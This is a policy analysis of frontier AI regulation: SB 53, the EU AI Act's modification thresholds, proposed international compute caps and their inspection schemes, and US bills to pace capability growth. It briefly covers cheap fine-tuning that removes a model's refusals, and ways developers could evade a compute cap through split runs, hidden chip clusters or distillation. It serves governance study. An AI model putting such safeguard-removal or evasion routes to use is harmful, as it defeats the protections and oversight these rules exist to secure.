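Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, and some provisions follow in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as including risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

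SB 53 also defines frontier models as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

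It is less clear how compute is counted when someone modifies another developer's model. If modifiers had to include the original developer's compute, anyone who spent $5 removing refusals from a frontier model might become a frontier developer. That would impose a large company's duties on hobbyists, so it seems more likely that modifiers count only their own compute, in which case almost none would be frontier developers.

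| | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models with the main risk duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Fine-tuning that shifts duties to the modifier | More than a third of the original compute | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | Total above 10²⁶, but it is unclear whose compute counts |
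| Responsibility for smaller changes | Original provider assesses foreseeable risks if the model has systemic risk | Original developer must take reasonable care | Probably none for the modifier |

SB 53 also uses a different baseline from NTIA's marginal-risk test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes an exception for information already available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer can't use this exception just because an existing open-weight model gives the same dangerous advice, whereas under NTIA's test that model would reduce or remove the marginal risk.

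### Who should have the duties?

One advantage of putting duties on modifiers is that they know what they changed and can test the result. Regulators could require them to look for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations worldwide, and that compliance costs could discourage smaller ones. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025. A compute threshold keeps the number of regulated modifiers manageable but exempts the people most likely to remove safeguards. A rule for anyone who knowingly publishes a model with its safeguards removed would be better targeted, though hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

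Regulators could instead make original developers limit dangerous modifications. There are far fewer original developers than modifiers, and those with closed models can screen customers' training data or decline to offer fine-tuning. But they might block too many useful changes, and a regulator with no power over modifiers couldn't step in if a developer's safeguards failed. For open-weight models, no known defence reliably withstands determined fine-tuning, so a strict duty to prevent dangerous modifications could amount to a ban on release. A more practical rule would require developers to test the model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and consider the results before publishing the weights.

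Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order seems sensible because testing a model before release can affect what attackers are able to download.

Liability could apply to modifiers regardless of how much compute they used. Governments could clarify how existing negligence law applies to them, and publish voluntary guidance, without creating a new regulatory system. Gomes says that companies deploying modified models already face liability under the EU's revised product liability rules. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for providers and licensees to divide responsibility by contract. But victims would have to show that the modification contributed to the harm, and a small modifier could not pay for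 the damage from a catastrophe. Someone already willing to commit a serious crime is also unlikely to worry about being sued.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. The rules could apply to companies that spend above a set amount each year on AI research or computing, which would cover five to ten firms in the United States. Regulators could then examine all of a company's activities, including how it protects its research and guards against sabotage by employees.

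One criticism of compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models like this also improve when given more compute to work on an answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. In mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10% to 20% of a frontier model's training compute. Even at 20%, a company could download a base model and repeat all the post-training with a quarter of the base model's training compute, which is below the EU's one-third threshold.

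Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that lawmakers would struggle to define training compute, because they would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data. The Commission has answered some of these questions. Its guidelines count the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded examples, but exclude safety tests and allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. They also exclude the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, so a student model can be much more capable than one would expect from its official total.

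Rules for large companies wouldn't directly cover small developers who modify existing models, and a high spending threshold could also miss some important developers of the original models. Zhipu spends far less on computing than Anthropic, yet it released GLM-5.3, whose hacking abilities worry governments. Regulators would need a much lower threshold to cover Zhipu, or a separate rule for developers whose models show dangerous abilities in tests.

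### Have the rules stopped any modifications?

Probably few, if any, of these rules have stopped or delayed a modification, though this is not established. SB 1047 never became law, and SB 53 mainly requires transparency. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet its one-third criterion. Even a modifier who meets it has to notify the Commission but does not have to wait for permission.

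Formal enforcement in Europe is also new. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. A company could have postponed or reduced a modification after such a discussion without announcing it. Others may have kept their training just below the threshold, which outsiders would also struggle to detect. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service has had a much clearer effect on modifications, and the company told customers it did so because of better models and cheaper prompting.

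## Proposals to cap the computing power used in training

Developers that exceed the compute thresholds in European or Californian law take on extra duties but can still train models of any size. Some proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute, or let governments limit how fast developers improve their models. None had become law by early December 2026.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty whose main provision is a worldwide cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cap might work in practice. Scher and colleagues are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger that AI could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter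 than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe. A cap would also affect the spread of today's abilities, though slowing that spread isn't their purpose.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that banned or supervised training according to its size.

| Training compute | Pre-training a new model | Any later training |
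|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The coalition's technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

That upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train V3 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the limit and GPT-5 66 times. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and better algorithms will make models at the limit more capable.

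By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Many were open-weight models that no agreement could recall, so the draft limits how much further anyone may train them. This would stop companies from substantially improving open models. For example, DeepSeek's upgrade from V3 to V3.2 increased the model's training compute by about a quarter, or roughly 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than seven times the limit on further training.

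The limit wouldn't prevent people from removing safeguards. For the 250-billion-weight model in the earlier example, removing refusals takes less than a six-thousandth of the compute at which monitoring starts, and adding specialist biology takes less than a twentieth.

### How to count training compute

Inspectors can estimate the compute for a training run from the model's design or from the hardware. The design method uses the rule of six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 2.3 trillion tokens needs

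6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.3 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP,

just under the cap. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed in practice and the length of the run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would finish this run in 28 days. If the chips were busy for eight weeks, the developer either trained for twice as long as it declared or used them for something else.

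Chips can do more operations per second when they use fewer bits for each number. The draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by changing the number format. It defines training as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also have to add up the compute used in successive runs on the same weights, or a developer could split a banned run into smaller runs that are each permitted.

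### Finding the chips and checking a run

Counting only works for chips that inspectors know about. Under the draft, any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these groups and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. They would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

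Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap for training a new model. A hidden group of this size would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of an existing model in 73 days. The draft is therefore weaker against secret changes to existing models than against secret training of new ones.

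Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and say finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Governments could look for the chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. The inspectors could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

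Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run. Suppose the developer saves the weights every 1,000 training steps. The inspectors pick one saved copy, train it on the next 1,000 batches of declared data and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the two match, apart from tiny numerical differences, the developer probably trained that stretch as declared.

They don't have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false, *n* random checks will miss all of the false ones with a probability of about

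(1 − f)ⁿ.

With 5% of the stretches false, 60 checks would miss them all less than 5% of the time.

To detect jobs that a developer never declared, which repeating a declared run can't reveal, the draft relies on cameras, permanent inspectors, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these can't show what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. Chips that report their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ones that a capable government couldn't secretly defeat.

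Inspection also exposes trade secrets, because foreign inspectors see the code and data. The draft forbids them to remove data or storage devices, but they can still remember a clever method. Scher and colleagues accept leaks as one of the drawbacks.

### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

As algorithms improve, a cap that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP allows a more capable model every year. The delay formula used earlier shows how much this matters. Compute at the cap doesn't grow, so only the yearly efficiency gain *r* remains, and the time until a capped developer can match an existing model is

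T = ln k / ln r,

where *k* is the compute that the existing model took, divided by the cap. To keep the ability of capped models constant instead, the cap would have to fall *r*-fold every year.

| Yearly efficiency gain (r) | Years to match Kimi K2.5 (k = 5.8) | Years to match GPT-5 (k = 66) | Cap needed after three years to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.3 | 10.3 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
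| 3-fold | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 1.8 | 10²¹ FLOP |

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold annual gain, based on a 2024 study. At that rate, the cap would have to halve every seven to eight months, and so would the limit on undeclared chips, falling from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

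They therefore propose also restricting research into better AI algorithms, which would lower *r* in the formula. If the restriction cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.2-fold, a capped developer would need 23 years to match GPT-5 instead of 3.8. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections.

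This is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a new algorithm can start with an idea and an experiment too small to need a large data centre. A single idea can also save a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. With r = 3, a secret discovery of that size would shorten the time needed to reach GPT-5's level by 1.8 years.

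The right value of *r* is uncertain, partly because some methods help large models more than small ones. One estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scale, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

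If future improvements also need large scale, developers limited by a cap will benefit less from them, and the cap will stay effective for longer than the threefold rate implies. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is much larger than the experiments behind the 1.5-fold estimate, so that rate is probably too slow for models at the cap.

Distillation could shorten the wait for a new model at GPT-5's level. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and a developer could train a new one on those models' answers. Epoch AI's comparison of open models suggests that this would reduce the training compute needed by at most a factor of six. A sixfold reduction would shorten the wait from 3.8 years to 2.2. Inspectors would see the training data and could refuse such runs, at least above 10²² FLOP.

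Even a 2.2-year delay is longer than any that the restrictions in force by 2026 have demonstrably caused. The cap would not stop the spread of GPT-5's capabilities, because anyone can download the equally capable Kimi K2.6. It would matter for abilities that only closed models have, because open-weight developers have usually matched those within four to eight months, partly by training larger models, which the cap would prevent.

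### Is compute a good measure of ability?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, treats training compute as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Regulators can estimate compute before training begins, but they can test a model's abilities only once training has produced something to test. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support thresholds like those governments had adopted.

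Hooker's objection is more damaging to a cap than to a filter. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests. If it misses a dangerous one, a regulator such as the European Commission can add that model later. Under a cap, the same errors mean banning a harmless model or permitting a dangerous one, so support for using compute as a filter does not amount to support for a cap.

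Scher and colleagues agree that limiting a model's abilities directly would be better. They settled for limiting training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

A cap on "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would tighten automatically as algorithms improved. But someone would have to decide how fast they were improving. In the table above, the caps needed after three years differ 300-fold between the lowest and highest estimates of *r*, and developers and regulators would have reasons to prefer different estimates.

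### Limiting the rate of improvement

US House members Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, under the bill, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Those inputs would presumably include compute.

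The draft gives no number. CAISI might, for example, allow the best score on Epoch AI's general index to rise by five points a year, compared with about ten a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer would learn its model's score only after training at least part of it, and might then have to stop or leave the model unused. The developer would also have a reason to make the model look weak in tests. A limit on compute is easier to check in advance, but as algorithms improve, developers could train more capable models within the same limit.

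The bill would allow emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and states could still pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

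A rival bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Licensing releases can keep a new ability from the public, but on its own it doesn't stop a developer from training the model and using it internally to build the next one.

Limits on American companies alone could let others catch up. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, nearly all Chinese, were about eight points behind the best American models on Epoch's index. If American models improved by five points a year and Chinese ones by ten, the gap would close in about 19 months. Scher and colleagues expect that if American companies paused completely, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

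Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would also slow down, because they would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. The evidence on distillation partly supports this, but Chinese developers would still make progress through their own engineering.

### Limiting the share of compute for research

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would limit the percentage of computing power that the largest AI developers could use for frontier research and development. This work includes training, experiments and running AI agents (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The limit would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on this work in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These companies would also have to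 wait before using a new model to automate their own research.

Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and advised one of the groups sponsoring it. Mowshowitz also endorses it in *RTFB* (2026) and says it could lead to absolute limits on AI ability. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

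A limit on the share delays progress once, but it doesn't keep progress slow, because the total can go on growing. Suppose the law halved the share that a company spends on research. Using the delay formula with r = 3 and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the company would fall behind its previous path by

ln 2 / (ln 3 + ln 2.5) = 0.34 years,

or about four months, and then continue at its old speed. Lifland and colleagues' August proposal for federal rules is much stricter. It suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else. If a company had been spending half on research, this tenfold cut would cost it nearly 14 months.

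The real delays would probably be longer, because fewer experiments would also slow improvements in efficiency. But regulators would have to keep reducing the share to slow progress permanently. Lifland and colleagues recommend adjusting the minimums as the government measures how fast models improve.

### Ways to improve a model under the cap

A cap on training doesn't count the compute that a reasoning model uses to answer a question, so the owner of an existing model could get better results from it without training it further. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they acknowledge that this kind of reasoning threatens it. They add that once developers have trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments will also have to control who runs it.

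The register of chips would partly limit the use of long reasoning. A model is trained once, but long reasoning uses computing power every time, so anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies of a model for days would need a lot of chips. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could still attempt a few valuable tasks.

Reinforcement learning complicates both the limits and the inspections. The draft allows only 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning after pre-training, a tenth of the cap for a new model. This limit would already constrain developers if post-training takes 10% to 20% of a frontier model's compute, as observers estimated in mid-2025. But much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers for a grader to score, which looks much like serving customers and could make it hard for inspectors to detect.

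To distinguish training a model from running one, the draft lets inspectors slow the connections between chips. The chips can then still run a model that answers questions, but they can't exchange the constant updates that training requires. However, those answers could be used to train a model somewhere else, so inspectors would have to find out where the answers went as well as what the chips were doing.

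Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. Eight hidden groups of 16 H100s, worth about $4 million in total at 2025 prices, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if the slow connections between them did not delay the run. The draft bans linking small groups in this way, but inspectors would have to find the groups to enforce the ban.

Training a model on the scale of GPT-5 within a year would be much harder to hide. It would take more than 130 such groups, with over 2,000 chips in total, and probably considerably more because slow connections would reduce their output. A buyer would have to acquire $66 million worth of chips without the purchases being traceable in sales records.

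### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out, which would also give them a reason to join. American export controls already rely on the same bottleneck in chipmaking, but smugglers and shell companies have got around them. A coalition that included China would close the largest gap in the existing controls, but it would depend on China to restrain its own chipmakers.

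If sales bans and sanctions failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. The draft needs some such threat because one successful project would defeat its purpose. But a government that wrongly suspected a secret training run might start a conflict over it, and such mistakes are more likely because it is uncertain whether small groups of chips can be found.

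### Power and lost benefits

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, each with a veto, and would decide which training methods everyone else could use. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but consider the present course worse because it might leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the agreement would give two governments lasting control over a useful technology with much less benefit.

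A cap would also protect the companies that are already ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep running models they had trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while a newcomer couldn't legally train anything similar. Other countries could adapt today's open-weight models to their languages within the limit on later training, but they couldn't train a competing model from scratch.

The lost benefits are harder to estimate. Exemptions could protect specialised systems, for instance in medicine, and people could keep using existing general models. But research that needs better general models would have to wait, perhaps for decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a long halt of diseases that AI could have cured. Amodei (2026) nevertheless called in *We Must Pace the Frontier*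 for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.
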